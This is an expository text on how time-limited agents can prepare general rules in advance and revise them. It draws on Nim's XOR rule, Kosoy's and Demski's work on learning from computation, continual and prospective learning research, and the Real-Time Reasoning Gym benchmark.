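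In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Bäckström published an earlier version of the theorem and warned against reading it too negatively. The theorem shows that some planning problems have no universal plan that is small, fast and complete, but it doesn't show that this is true of most useful problems. If a fast method can find the shortest plan for a problem, that method already provides a good universal plan. Jonsson and Bäckström thought universal plans would very probably have great advantages in rapidly changing environments.

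An agent can sometimes make its policy much smaller by accepting longer solutions. In 1994, Bart Selman showed, under a similar assumption, that even the blocks world has a goal for which no small, fast universal plan always gives the shortest solution. Blockhead moves unwanted blocks to the table even if another order would take fewer moves.

### Choosing at random

Jonsson and colleagues also proposed a universal plan that chooses its actions at random. It works for symmetric problems, in which the agent can undo any action with another. Suitable versions of the blocks world and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle have this property. At each step, the agent checks whether it has reached the goal. If not, it lists the states it could reach with one action and picks one at random.

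The program is small and each choice is quick. In a symmetric problem, no action can trap the agent, so it will eventually reach the goal if the goal is reachable. If the agent hasn't succeeded after a very long time, it reports that the goal is probably impossible to reach. The designer can make the chance of a false report as small as desired by making the agent wait longer.

The drawback is that the agent may need many actions. If the problem has V states and E pairs of neighbouring states, the agent needs at most V × E actions on average. For a problem described by only ten yes-or-no facts, this limit can exceed 500 million. The actual number is often much lower, but some symmetric problems need exponentially many actions even by the shortest route.

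The researchers compared this method with Graphplan, a leading planner at the time. Graphplan was clearly faster in the blocks world, but the random method solved larger versions of a puzzle with extremely long solutions than Graphplan did. They suggested that random choice does well when a large share of the available actions lead toward the goal. In that puzzle, each state has only two possible actions, and one of them is right. The blocks world may have many blocks to move and many places to put them.

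These problems did not change while the programs worked on them. In a changing world, the random agent would always respond to the current state, but most of its choices would be useless because it has no way to tell which actions suit that state.

### Situations that share a response

Working out responses in advance is therefore practical when a few general rules can sort a huge number of situations into classes that each need only one response, and the agent can quickly tell which class its situation belongs to. For example, Blockhead's rule for clearing a block covers every arrangement of the blocks above it, so a new arrangement needs no new entry.

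Agents can also make their surroundings easier to classify. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) argues that the conventions agents maintain can simplify the computation their activities require. For example, a cook who always returns the knives to the same drawer needs only one rule for finding a knife, even if the rest of the kitchen changes.

Someone still has to find the classes, which may take a lot of reasoning before the agent acts. How useful the classes are also depends on the goal. Suppose each of the eight lanes in Freeway has one car, which can be in any of 20 positions, giving 20⁸, or about 26 billion, combinations. To tell whether the next step is safe, the player needs only the rule of motion and the position of the car in the next lane, so the same short calculation works for every combination. The quickest way across depends on how the gaps in all eight lanes line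 up, so far fewer combinations share an answer.

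## What can reasoning about general rules achieve when there is no time to reason about the case?

Before it has to act, an agent can use spare time to look for classes of situations that call for the same response. If those classes don't change, what it finds remains useful even when each situation changes too quickly for it to think about. Nim, a game simple enough to check by hand, shows how much difference this can make.

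### Nim with changing heaps

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose a screen shows three heaps that change every second. An agent scores a point if it names a winning move for the position on the screen when it answers.

If the heaps are 3, 4 and 5, the only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1. The agent could find this move by game-tree search, which tries every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game. The program is short because it contains little more than the rules, but there are 431,128 ways to play on from this position. A search that stores the positions it has already examined has at most 120 to consider, which a computer can do almost instantly. With three heaps of up to 1,000 counters, however, there are about a billion positions.

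Suppose the search takes ten seconds even for small heaps. By the time it finishes, the heaps might be 3, 4 and 6. The winning move is now to cut the heap of 3 to 2, and cutting it to 1 would let the opponent win.

The agent could instead prepare a table of best moves. Heaps never grow during play, so a game that starts with heaps of 3, 4 and 5 counters has 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 possible positions, including the first one and the empty board. If the agent works out the best move for each beforehand, it can answer at once in that game, but the table has no entry for heaps of 3, 4 and 6.

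A third method uses the XOR ("exclusive or") operation. The agent writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. An odd count gives 1 and an even count gives 0.

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result, 010, is 2 in binary. If it were 0, the player to move would have no winning move. Since it isn't, the player should make it 0. Only the twos column is odd, and only the heap of 3 has a 1 in that column. Changing that 1 to 0 turns 011 into 001, so the player should cut the heap to 1.

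The rule works because a move changes exactly one heap, so it switches at least one column between even and odd. Any move from a result of 0 therefore leaves a different result. A player who faces a result other than 0 can restore 0 by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping that heap's digit in every odd column. This makes the heap smaller because its leftmost changed digit goes from 1 to 0. A player who leaves 0 once can therefore do so after each of their turns until no counters remain.

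| Method | Length of the program | Time to answer | Positions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-tree search | Short | Ten seconds | All |
| Table | 120 entries | Almost none | Heaps of up to 3, 4 and 5 |
| XOR rule | Short | Almost none | All |

The table and the XOR rule both follow from the rules of the game, so an agent that knows those rules can work out either one before it sees any position on the screen.

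### Learning with a computer attached

In 2019, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy proposed a general account of how an agent could benefit from this kind of preparation. She called it Turing reinforcement learning, after the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The agent learns from reward as usual, but it can also run any program for a limited time on an attached computer. It assumes from the start that a program's results will be consistent with one another, and learns the rest by running programs.

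The agent can then use programs to describe parts of the world. For example, it might assume that the winning moves on the screen are those a game-tree search would find, without assuming anything about how the heaps change. Kosoy argues as follows.

1. A short program P correctly describes some part of the world. Because P is short, the agent needs relatively few observations to learn this.
2. P is slow. By the time the agent has run it on the current situation, it may be too late to use the answer.
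3. A program Q always gives the same answers as P and gives them quickly. But Q is long, so the agent would need a very large number of observations to learn directly that Q describes the world.
4. In its free time, the agent uses the computer to learn that P and Q agree.
5. The agent now knows that P describes the world and that Q agrees with P, so it acts on Q.

In the Nim example, the search is P and the table can serve as Q. The XOR rule is an unusually good Q because it is short as well as fast.

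A standard bound from learning theory shows why the length of a program matters. Suppose that observations are independent, that some program of K bits fits the world exactly, and that the agent picks any program of that length that fits everything it has seen. Then

(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

observations are enough to make its error rate at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error rate of 5% and a probability of 99%, a program of 100 bits needs about 1,500 observations and one of 10,000 bits about 139,000.

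Suppose a situation comes up once a minute and the agent has one second to respond. It can gather enough observations for the short program in about a day, but would need 96 days for the long one. If P takes ten seconds to run, the agent can't use it to respond in time. But instead of waiting for more observations, it can run P on 139,000 invented situations and look for a fast program that matches the results. These runs take 16 days on one processor, or about four hours on a hundred.

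The bound covers only the number of examples. Finding a 10,000-bit program that fits them can take much more computing than generating them, and Kosoy simply assumes that the agent has plenty of computing power in its free time.

Kosoy also suggested that a theorem about such an agent should cover true descriptions of the world that combine a physical part, such as "the world behaves like P", with a purely mathematical part, such as "P and Q agree". The theorem should guarantee that the agent learns to exploit the combination once it has made enough observations for the complexity of the physical part and enough computer runs for the complexity of the mathematical part. Without the computer, the agent would have to learn everything from observations.

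### Many tries before the first real one

Kosoy was responding to Abram Demski, who also works on the mathematical theory of agents. Demski had argued that an agent can learn a great deal by reasoning before it observes a situation, just as it can by watching before it acts. An agent that learns only from its own actions can't be expected to get things right on the first try, but one that also learns from logic can try many times in its reasoning before its first real attempt.

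Demski's main example is chess. A player who has just learned the rules can't yet play well, and one way to improve is to play many real games. Demski thinks a capable agent should instead be able to improve by playing against itself in thought. Once it knows the rules, its progress should depend more on how long it has to think than on how many games it has played.

Kosoy objected that the agent still has to learn the rules of chess from somewhere. Demski agreed, and said he meant an agent with enough experience to work out the rules, perhaps without ever having played, but not enough to play well. In both accounts, then, the agent learns from experience what kind of world it is in, and works out how to act there by reasoning.

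In one of Kosoy's examples, thinking time replaces repeated play against another agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players who meet many times can keep up cooperation by copying each other's last move. In Kosoy's version, the players meet only once, and each submits a program that can read the other's. The programs must always have an answer ready because the run may end at any step. One possible program starts with "cooperate", simulates the other program and keeps copying its latest answer. Kosoy claims that if the chance of stopping at each step is small enough and both players submit this program, neither can gain by submitting a different one.

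Practising on imagined situations helps an agent only if they resemble the ones it will face. Demski says the agent must work out for itself which imagined situations are relevantly similar to its own. Anyone who gave it a list of suitable practice problems would have done part of the reasoning for it.

### Does the agent need formal logic?

Demski treats logic, like prediction, as a source of feedback for an agent. The agent ultimately wants reward, but judging its ideas by reward alone would waste much of what it observes, so it also judges them by how well they predict. Logical puzzles give it more feedback, and it can make up as many as it likes without new observations. Demski would not limit these puzzles to computations that are certain to finish, since that could exclude some questions worth learning from.

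Kosoy accepted that an agent could learn from computations but doubted that it needed formal logic. However a question is phrased, the agent will only run a program for a limited time. Logic could help with this limit by letting the agent prove theorems about programs it cannot run, but Kosoy thought that this approach would either be infeasible or do nothing that a simpler method could not. She also wanted to know precisely what an agent gains by making up puzzles before anyone builds an agent that makes them up.

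Demski replied that proving theorems about slow programs was not his main reason for bringing in logic. An agent that tests ways of reasoning on programs it can run may find some that also work on programs it can't run. Kosoy agreed that this idea had merit and said that Turing reinforcement learning could account for it. By then, they disagreed more about how to study the agent than about what it should do.

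An agent can get far in Nim without formal logic. A simple machine that reads the three heap sizes one binary column at a time can recognise a position with no winning move. It needs only two states, because it only has to remember whether any column so far had an odd number of 1s. In 1987, Dana Angluin published a method for learning such machines by asking whether particular inputs belong to the class and receiving counterexamples to wrong guesses. For the Nim machine, her method needs at most 17 questions before it makes the right guess. The agent can answer each question by running the slow search, and none involves a heap larger than 3.

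Reading the heaps in binary columns matters a great deal here, because no machine with a fixed number of states can recognise these positions from decimal digits. Someone who gave the agent binary columns would therefore have given it a large part of the answer.

The agent also can't be certain that its guess is right just because it has passed every test. A rule that used only the last three binary digits of each heap would make no mistakes with heaps of up to 7, but it would find no winning move for a single heap of 8, although taking the whole heap wins at once. The argument about odd and even columns rules out such failures for heaps of every size. An agent that will meet only small heaps can manage without this proof, but one that relies on the rule beyond the range it has tested has good reason to want it. The agent could also prove in advance how long a method will take to answer.

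### What the agent should be compared with

Demski and Kosoy both wanted to express the benefit of reasoning in terms of regret. Kosoy usually tried to guarantee that an agent's regret would stay low. Demski was more interested in defining regret in a way that would explain abilities people already have, such as judging how likely an unproved mathematical statement is to be true. His example was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to such statements. It is far too slow to use, but he thought it had clarified what it means to assign those probabilities well.

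In later notes, Kosoy considers three benchmarks for measuring regret. The first is an agent that never consults the computer. On the Nim screen, such an agent would not know what the search would find, so low regret relative to it would be easy to achieve and would mean little. The second is an agent that already knows the output of every program. It would always name a winning move, but this standard is too strict because a real agent has to spend time running programs. Kosoy prefers the third, which is the best policy that includes running programs and acting on the results. To have low regret by this standard, an agent must learn to use facts such as "P and Q agree", but it doesn't have to know the outputs of all programs from the start.

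This describes what an agent gains by reasoning about general rules, but not how much it gains. Quantifying the gain would require a bound showing how regret falls as the agent gets more free time, which Kosoy's argument about P and Q doesn't provide.

### What has been proved

When Kosoy first proposed Turing reinforcement learning, she had not worked out its details. She hoped to build on existing regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses, which describe only some features of the world. The steps involving P and Q make it plausible that such an agent would do well, but they do not prove it.

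By 2023, she had renamed these learners metacognitive agents, because standard reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding proposal, lists them as one of her research group's three main areas of work. It presents them as a way to explain how agents reason about mathematics and avoid irreversible mistakes.

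One of her sketches concerns such mistakes. The agent has a model that predicts what would follow any history, but finding the best policy for this model would take too long. It therefore treats the model as a simulator program and studies it for simpler regularities, such as a rule for telling which actions are safe. A second algorithm uses these regularities to act. An agent learning Snake this way could crash thousands of times in the simulator without losing a real game.

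In the simplest version of the sketch, the agent does all its studying before it starts to act. In a more realistic version, it keeps studying while it acts, and studies only histories that begin with what has already happened. This helps it choose what to think about, since it can ignore situations that can no longer arise. But the model must already predict well enough for what the agent learns from it to hold in the world.

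Kosoy has also conjectured that an agent could never run out of useful things to learn from computation, because any description of how programs behave that an agent could learn would leave out some further pattern. It is hard to define "pattern" in a way that excludes memorised facts. Requiring a pattern to explain infinitely many cases isn't enough, because even 2 + 2 = 4 settles the output of infinitely many programs that begin by checking it. Kosoy thinks her latest definition probably makes the conjecture true but has not proved it. Even if it is true, the further patterns may be irrelevant to the agent's task. For example, an agent that has proved the XOR rule has nothing more to learn about choosing moves in Nim.

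The results with full proofs are about incomplete hypotheses and don't involve an attached computer. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses from a set of options and sees the outcome of each choice. The true hypothesis limits what the average outcome of each option can be, and an adversary chooses freely within those limits. The learner doesn't know the true hypothesis. Its regret is how far its payoff falls short of what it could have guaranteed against any adversary if it had known the hypothesis.

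For one special case, in which the limits are linear equations, they give a learner whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. No learner can do substantially better as T grows. The learner's computing time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem. Several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient learner.

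The theorem supports one part of Kosoy's original plan. It shows that an agent can sometimes learn a rule that covers only part of its world, and use it well, with a reasonable amount of computation. It doesn't address whether the agent can move work into its free time, because the game pauses before each round until the learner is ready. A polynomial-time learner could still be too slow if the world kept changing while it computed.

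Kosoy and Pathak point out that a learner with an exponentially slow method can technically meet a polynomial time limit by putting off its longest computations until enough data has arrived. They therefore also require an efficient learner's regret to stay below T raised to a fixed exponent less than 1, which rules out learners that improve only after extremely long delays.

### Spreading the cost over many uses

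How much an agent gains from a general rule depends on how often it can use the rule. Suppose a rule adds 0.2 to the payoff of each decision, the agent makes one decision a second, and the rule stays valid for 10,000 seconds. The total gain is 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000. If the agent worked out the rule before the first of these decisions, the gain is the same whether the reasoning took a minute or a year.

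If an agent spends a full day reasoning about a general rule and then uses the rule in 10,000 decisions, it has done 8.6 seconds of reasoning per decision, even if it has only one second to make each one. Reasoning about a particular case can't be spread over many decisions in this way. If an answer would improve one decision by 0.5 but takes two seconds to find, and the case changes after one second, the answer adds nothing.

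The gain is smaller if the agent has to look for the rule during the period in which it is valid. If f is the number of decisions per second, g the gain per decision, L the time for which the rule stays valid, D the part of that time the agent spends finding it, and C any other cost of the reasoning, the net gain is

f × g × (L − D) − C,

as long as D is less than L. In the example, an agent that spends the first 4,000 seconds looking for the rule gains 1,200 before other costs. If it needs 10,000 seconds or more, the rule comes too late to be of any use, as an answer about a single case might. A general rule gives the agent much longer to think, but the time is still limited.

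An agent that reasons before observing also has to guess which rules it will need. If it prepares for ten kinds of situation and only one occurs, the gain from that one has to outweigh the effort of reasoning about all ten. If the gain is 2,000 and each preparation reduces it by 150, preparing for ten kinds of situation leaves 500, but preparing for twenty leaves a loss of 1,000. It is therefore best to prepare for situations that are likely to come up or that share many rules with others.

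### Turning slow knowledge into fast rules

Researchers had studied how to prepare fast answers long before Kosoy's proposal. In knowledge compilation, a program spends time offline translating what it knows into a form that makes questions quick to answer. This works best when the knowledge stays fixed and only the questions change. For example, a program could compile a description of an engine once and then use the compiled version to diagnose many faults.

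In 1991, Bart Selman and Henry Kautz suggested compiling a description into two simpler ones. The first includes only things that follow from the original, so whatever it implies must be true. The second assumes more than the original does, so whatever it doesn't imply doesn't follow from the original. A program can answer many questions quickly from one or the other. If neither settles the question, the program can return to the slow original or, if there is no time, treat the answer as unknown.

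Explanation-based learning starts from a single solved problem. The agent uses what it already knows to explain why the solution worked, then drops every detail that the explanation didn't need. For example, suppose the agent wins a game of Nim with two heaps of four counters by always taking as many from one heap as its opponent just took from the other. The explanation depends on the heaps being equal, but not on their having four counters each. The agent can therefore store the rule that in any two-heap game, it should make the heaps equal whenever possible. The rules of Nim already implied this, but storing it means the agent no longer has to search for a move.

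Stored rules can also slow an agent down. In 1988, Steven Minton called attention to what became known as the utility problem. Before a program can use a rule, it has to check whether the rule applies, and it pays for the check even when the answer is no. Minton measured the utility of a rule as

(average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average time needed to check it.

Suppose a rule saves 50 milliseconds when it applies, but applies in only one situation out of 50. Its average saving is one millisecond. If checking it takes two milliseconds each time, the agent is faster without it, even though the rule is correct. Minton's program, which learned rules to guide a planner, estimated how much time each rule saved and how much time checking it took, and discarded rules that were not worth keeping.

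In a dynamic environment, checking rules also gives the world more time to change. The earlier toy model, in which stale choices earn nothing and relevant changes arrive at rate λ, gives a simple test. If the agent currently earns V per decision, a new rule that adds g to the average payoff but delays every decision by a short time m is worth storing only if

g > λ × m × V.

With V = 0.5, a rule that adds 0.001 and takes a millisecond to check is worthwhile only if fewer than two relevant changes occur per second. A large collection of rules can therefore help in a slowly changing world but hurt in a faster one.

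Many rules share conditions, and an agent can save time by organising its rules to check each shared condition only once. In 1995, Robert Doorenbos described a matching method that allowed several learning programs to build up more than 100,000 rules with little slowdown. In such a program, each new rule adds much less time than checking it separately would take, so more rules are worth keeping.

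### When preparation is possible

An agent that has no time to reason about the case can make up for it by reasoning about general rules only if it has had spare time beforehand. A new agent that has to act at once has had no spare time, and neither has one that is always busy, unless it can reason on a separate processor. The agent also needs to know something about its future. If it can't tell whether it will have to play Nim or drive a taxi, ten free hours are of little use to it.

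The rules must also stay the same long enough for the reasoning to be worth the effort. If the screen started showing a game in which players could take counters from two heaps at once, the XOR rule would no longer give the right moves.

The agent has to recognise quickly which rule applies, and a familiar problem can look very different. In Northcott's game, each row of a board has one white counter and one black counter. On each turn, a player moves one of their own counters any distance along its row without jumping over the other counter. A player who cannot move loses. The gaps between the counters act as Nim heaps. A player can widen a gap by retreating, but the opponent can restore it by advancing the same distance, so retreating doesn't change who wins. An agent that sees the connection to Nim can use the XOR rule immediately, while one that misses it may start a long search for an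 answer it already knows in another form.

Finally, a fast equivalent has to exist, and the agent has to be able to find it. In the game of Chomp, two players take turns biting a rectangular chocolate bar divided into squares. A player chooses a square and eats it along with every remaining square that isn't below it or to its left. The square in the bottom left corner is poisoned, and whoever eats it loses. The first player can always win if the bar has more than one square. If the second player had a winning reply to a first bite of only the top right square, the first player could have started with that reply instead, because every first bite removes the top right square. But this proof doesn't identify the winning first bite, and nobody knows a fast rule that finds it for every bar, so an agent could know that a winning first bite exists without knowing which one it is.

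The theorems on universal plans show that some families of problems probably have no small, fast program that always succeeds. For these problems, the agent has to accept a rule that is sometimes wrong or covers only some cases. Such a rule can still be useful if it does better than the default action or the agent's quick guess.

An agent that has had no chance to prepare and has no time to reason about the case can rely only on what its designer or training gave it, which may include the XOR rule. But computation at design time faces most of the same limits as the agent's own reasoning. The designer has to guess which situations the agent will meet, and a rule may stop being true before the agent uses it. The designer also can't supply a fast method if none exists. For Chomp, the designer could store winning moves for small bars, but the agent would have to guess on larger ones.

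## When should a general rule be fixed, and when revised?

A general rule stays true through changes of state, so an agent has longer to reason about it, but most rules outside mathematics eventually change too. A rule that takes a long time to learn may be out of date by the time the agent trusts it. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund et al., 2023) gives the example of a program that predicts electricity prices. At the end of each month, its operators train a new model on the past twelve months of data and use it for the next month. The data is on average six months old when they start using the model and seven months old by the end of the month. Using only recent data would make the model more up to date but leave it with fewer examples, and training more often would take more computation.

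### How much weight should old observations get?

In a simpler example from the same work, an agent estimates a number that drifts. At each step, the new value is η times the old one plus a random change, so the value drifts slowly if η is close to 1. The agent sees the value with some noise. After each observation Y, it changes its estimate U to

U + α(Y − U).

The estimate depends only on the latest observation if the step size α is 1, and hardly moves if α is close to 0. The best α is smaller when the value drifts more slowly. At the noise level in the example, it is about 0.59 for the faster drift (η = 0.9) and 0.25 for the slower drift (η = 0.99). All observations before the latest five then have about 1% of the total weight in the faster case and 24% in the slower one.

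If the value never changed, the agent should keep reducing α as evidence accumulated. An agent that does this in a changing world effectively keeps its rule fixed and falls further and further behind, because the world may change many times before the agent has made one substantial correction.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a learning agent in a small simulated world where the effects of actions changed at random. When changes were more frequent, the agent did best with a stronger push to recheck actions it had not taken recently. To the researchers' surprise, the best step size, which controls how large the agent's corrections are, was 0.2 at both rates of change they tried.

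### Learning without end

Their general proposal is to judge an agent by its average reward over an unlimited time, subject to a limit on how much it can compute at each step, which is a form of time pressure. One drawback is that performance over any finite period doesn't affect this average, so an agent that performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps can still get a perfect score.

Theorists often study agents whose regret per step shrinks to zero as they learn. An agent with limited computation may never reach zero regret per step, even if the rules of the world stay fixed. Suppose an agent must predict a sequence of zeros and ones in which each digit differs from the last with a fixed but unknown probability p. An agent with enough memory can learn p. An agent that can store only one bit does best by storing the last digit and relying on its initial guess about p. If p is equally likely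 to be 0.1 or 0.8, the average is 0.45, so this agent always predicts that the digit will stay the same. When p is actually 0.8, it is right only 20% of the time and never improves, while an agent that knew p would be right 80% of the time.

An agent with limited capacity also has to forget things. Forgetting lowers its average reward only if it needs the information again and is slow to relearn it. In an experiment testing this, neural networks learned to recognise handwritten digits with scrambled pixels and labels. Every second task used the same scrambling, and each of the others used a new one that never came back. An agent that could store 1,000 past examples forgot the one-off tasks much faster than one that could store a million, but their average accuracy was similar.

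Another agent erased its network and its stored examples after every task. When tasks were short, it did worse than an agent that never erased anything. When each task lasted 20,000 steps, it did only slightly worse, because it spent little of that time relearning. With very small networks, it did better, because the agent that erased nothing gradually lost its ability to learn new tasks.

### Learning how fast the world changes

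An agent can also benefit from learning how long its knowledge will last. In another example, an agent tosses one of two coins at each step and earns 1 for heads. Coin 1 lands heads 80% of the time. Coin 2 either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. At each step, a new coin of the same kind replaces coin 2 with probability q.

Suppose q is 0.001 and coin 2 has just landed tails. Its chance of landing heads at the next step is only 0.0005. But a coin that always lands heads lasts for about 1,000 steps, so the agent should try coin 2 again from time to time. If q is 0.999, the last result is almost useless for predicting the next, and the agent should always toss coin 1. Kumar and colleagues conclude that an agent that doesn't know q needs to learn about it.

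To see how much this knowledge is worth, suppose the agent keeps tossing coin 2 as long as it lands heads, and otherwise tries it once every m steps. The table compares the best policy for each q with a fixed m of 125.

| Replacement probability q | Best policy | Average reward | Average reward with m = 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | m ≈ 400 | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| 0.001 | m ≈ 125 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
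| 0.01 | m ≈ 40 | 0.880 | 0.869 |
| 0.999 | Always toss coin 1 | 0.800 | 0.795 |

If it starts with a sensible interval, an agent that never learns q loses at most about 0.01 per step in these four worlds. A rule can therefore stay fixed if it works reasonably well in all the worlds the agent is likely to meet. Learning q matters more if the agent would otherwise use a bad rule, such as tossing coin 2 at every step, which earns 0.5 on average.

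### Does every agent have to keep learning?

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that explicit limits on an agent's capacity are hard to measure and enforce outside simple examples. They instead treat the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, which is its world. In this model, the world always has more capacity than the agent, and an agent that stops learning is suboptimal however large it is.

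This conclusion depends on the agent's goal. The agent there tries to maximise "interactivity", a measure of its ability to keep adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. An agent with that goal loses if it stops learning, but an agent that only has to play Nim may not.

### Predicting how a rule will change

An agent that revises its rule only after the world has changed uses an outdated rule until it finishes revising. If the change follows a pattern, the agent can learn the pattern instead. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner that uses past data to choose a sequence of rules, one for each future moment. This is equivalent to a single rule that takes time as an input.

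In one example from De Silva and colleagues, the data are zeros and ones, and the probability of a one is 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. Any fixed prediction is right half the time. Predicting a repeat of the last digit is right only 32% of the time, because the odds reverse at every step. A rule that predicts zero at odd steps and one at even steps is right 80% of the time, the best possible result. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions about how the data change, a learner that fits such time-dependent rules to past data approaches the lowest achievable error.

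Some changes can't be predicted far ahead. If a digit flips with probability 0.9 at every step, the best prediction is wrong 10% of the time one step ahead but about 45% of the time ten steps ahead. A longer sequence of rules would then add almost nothing, so the agent has to keep observing.

The learner also needs a suitable way to represent time. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) compared sines and cosines of different wavelengths with powers of time t, such as t² and t³. The waves worked best when two tasks alternated every ten steps, and the powers when the task shifted steadily in one direction. Each did poorly on the other kind of change. The designer or the agent must therefore find out what kind of change to expect.

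### The foraging experiment

*Prospective Learning* mostly concerns predictions that don't affect what happens next. *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Foraging* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to an agent that acts. The agent moves along a track of seven cells, at most one cell per step. Two of the cells, three steps apart, provide rewards. A new reward appears at each of them every ten steps and then decays, with the second cell's rewards appearing five steps after the first's. To collect a reward while it is fresh, the agent has to set off before the reward appears.

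The program ProForg learns to predict the immediate reward at each position and time, and the total reward that will follow. It uses these predictions to compare possible paths over the next few steps, takes the first step of the best path, and then updates its predictions. After 200 steps of nearly random movement, it needed about 20 more to reach the best possible performance. A version that kept moving at random while it learned needed about four times as much data.

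Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms never reached the best performance, however long they ran, unless the researchers gave them the time as an input. With that input, both succeeded, but they needed orders of magnitude more steps than ProForg. ProForg's greater speed may have other causes, such as its search through possible paths.

The rewards followed an exactly repeating schedule, which suits the waves the researchers used to represent time. The researchers also counted steps rather than computing time, although ProForg retrained its models on all its data at each update. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn a pattern of change from little experience, but not that it could do so fast enough in a world that keeps changing while it computes.

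### Choosing early how to use later knowledge

An agent can fix in advance how it will use what it learns later, rather than fixing an action. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes such a procedure for a logical inductor, whose beliefs about mathematical statements improve the longer it runs. To decide at stage n, the agent does the following.

1. It runs the inductor to a much earlier stage, f(n). If f(n) = log n and n is a million, this is about stage 14.
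2. It uses these early beliefs to estimate the expected utility of various policies. Each policy is a program that takes the beliefs at stage n as input and returns an action.
3. It picks the policy with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random choices that let it learn about other policies.
4. It runs the inductor to stage n, gives the resulting beliefs to the policy, and takes the action.

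Demski devised this for decision problems about prediction, not for time pressure. In one such problem, a reliable predictor looks at a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent to pay, say, 100. If it is even, the predictor pays the agent 10,000, but only if the agent would have paid in the odd case. Before the agent can compute the digit, both cases look equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. Once the agent knows that the digit is odd, paying just loses 100, so an agent that chooses its policy at that point will refuse. Such an agent gets nothing when the digit is even.

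If f(n) is too late, the agent already knows the digit and loses the benefit of early commitment. If f(n) is too early, the agent chooses its policy from poor beliefs and may pick a foolish one. A function f that grows more slowly handles more problems of this kind, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" and offers no principle for choosing f.

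In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo suggested adding another level, in which an even earlier stage decides how to use the beliefs at stage f(n). Martín Soto replied that this only moves the problem, because each extra level gives more protection against learning too much before committing but leaves more of the decision to a stage that knows very little. He argued that no general solution exists, because an agent can know which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information or was lucky in its starting beliefs.

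Only the structure carries over to fast-changing worlds. A Freeway player can decide before the game to step forward whenever the rule of motion shows that the next lane will be clear, then fill in the cars' positions during play. The player commits early because there will be no time to choose a policy during play, not because knowing the positions would lead to a worse choice. Demski worries that his method locks the agent into its policy, but an agent that commits early only for lack of time can revise its policy whenever it has time to spare.

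### Reasoning within the lifetime of a rule

How long an agent should spend on choosing a rule depends on how long the rule will last. Suppose a rule stays valid for a time L, and after thinking for a time t the agent finds a version that earns 1 − e^(−kt) per hour. The agent earns nothing while it thinks, so its total is

(L − t)(1 − e^(−kt)).

With k = 1 per hour, the agent should think for about 0.8 hours if the rule lasts 2 hours, 2.2 hours if it lasts 10, and 4.6 hours if it lasts 100. When a rule lasts longer, the agent should think about it for longer but spend a smaller share of the rule's lifetime thinking.

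An agent has to finish reasoning about a fact or rule while it still holds, and early enough to use the result. This limit applies at every level, from the positions of the cars around a taxi to its braking distance on a dry road and the rule for how braking depends on the weather. Even a designer looking for a bounded-optimal program, the best one for a given machine and environment, has to finish before the environment becomes a different one.

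Rules about change also take longer to learn than the things that change, because the agent has to see several changes first. In the coin game with q = 0.001, half of all replacements make no visible difference, so an agent that tossed coin 2 at every step would see a change only about once every 2,000 steps. It would need about 20,000 steps to see ten changes, and its estimate of q would then typically be off by about 30%. If q changed every 5,000 steps, the estimate would be out of date before the agent finished making it, and the agent would do better to keep trying coin 2 at a fixed interval.

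## Can slow reasoning run alongside fast action?

An agent whose reasoning takes longer than the situation lasts can let another process act in the meantime. In the recurrent models of Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot followed its latest policy while a planner computed the next one. Similarly, a slow language model can reason while a fast one chooses the moves. But the slow model works from an old observation, so this helps only if its conclusions are still useful in the new state.

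### The Real-Time Reasoning Gym

In November 2025, Wen and colleagues introduced the Real-Time Reasoning Gym to test such designs. Its versions of Freeway, Snake and Overcooked keep running while the agent reasons. The team varied the time pressure by advancing each game after every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens, and separately set three levels of difficulty. Harder levels had a road that took more moves to cross in Freeway, more obstacles in Snake, or a longer kitchen counter to walk around in Overcooked.

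Each agent played every setting 32 times, four times on each of eight versions of the game. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result any agent achieved in that game.

The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers without long reasoning, and chose a move at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1 and reasoned for as many steps as it took to write a list of moves. A third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models in parallel threads.

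1. R1 receives the state of the game and starts working out a plan. It keeps reasoning about that state while the game moves on.
2. V3 starts shortly before the end of each step, when a fixed number of tokens remains.
3. V3 receives the newest state and everything R1 has written so far, even if R1 is in the middle of its reasoning. V3's instructions warn that this guidance may be out of date and that it doesn't have to follow it.
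4. V3 chooses a move before the step ends, and the game advances.
5. When R1 has finished its plan, it starts again from a newer state.

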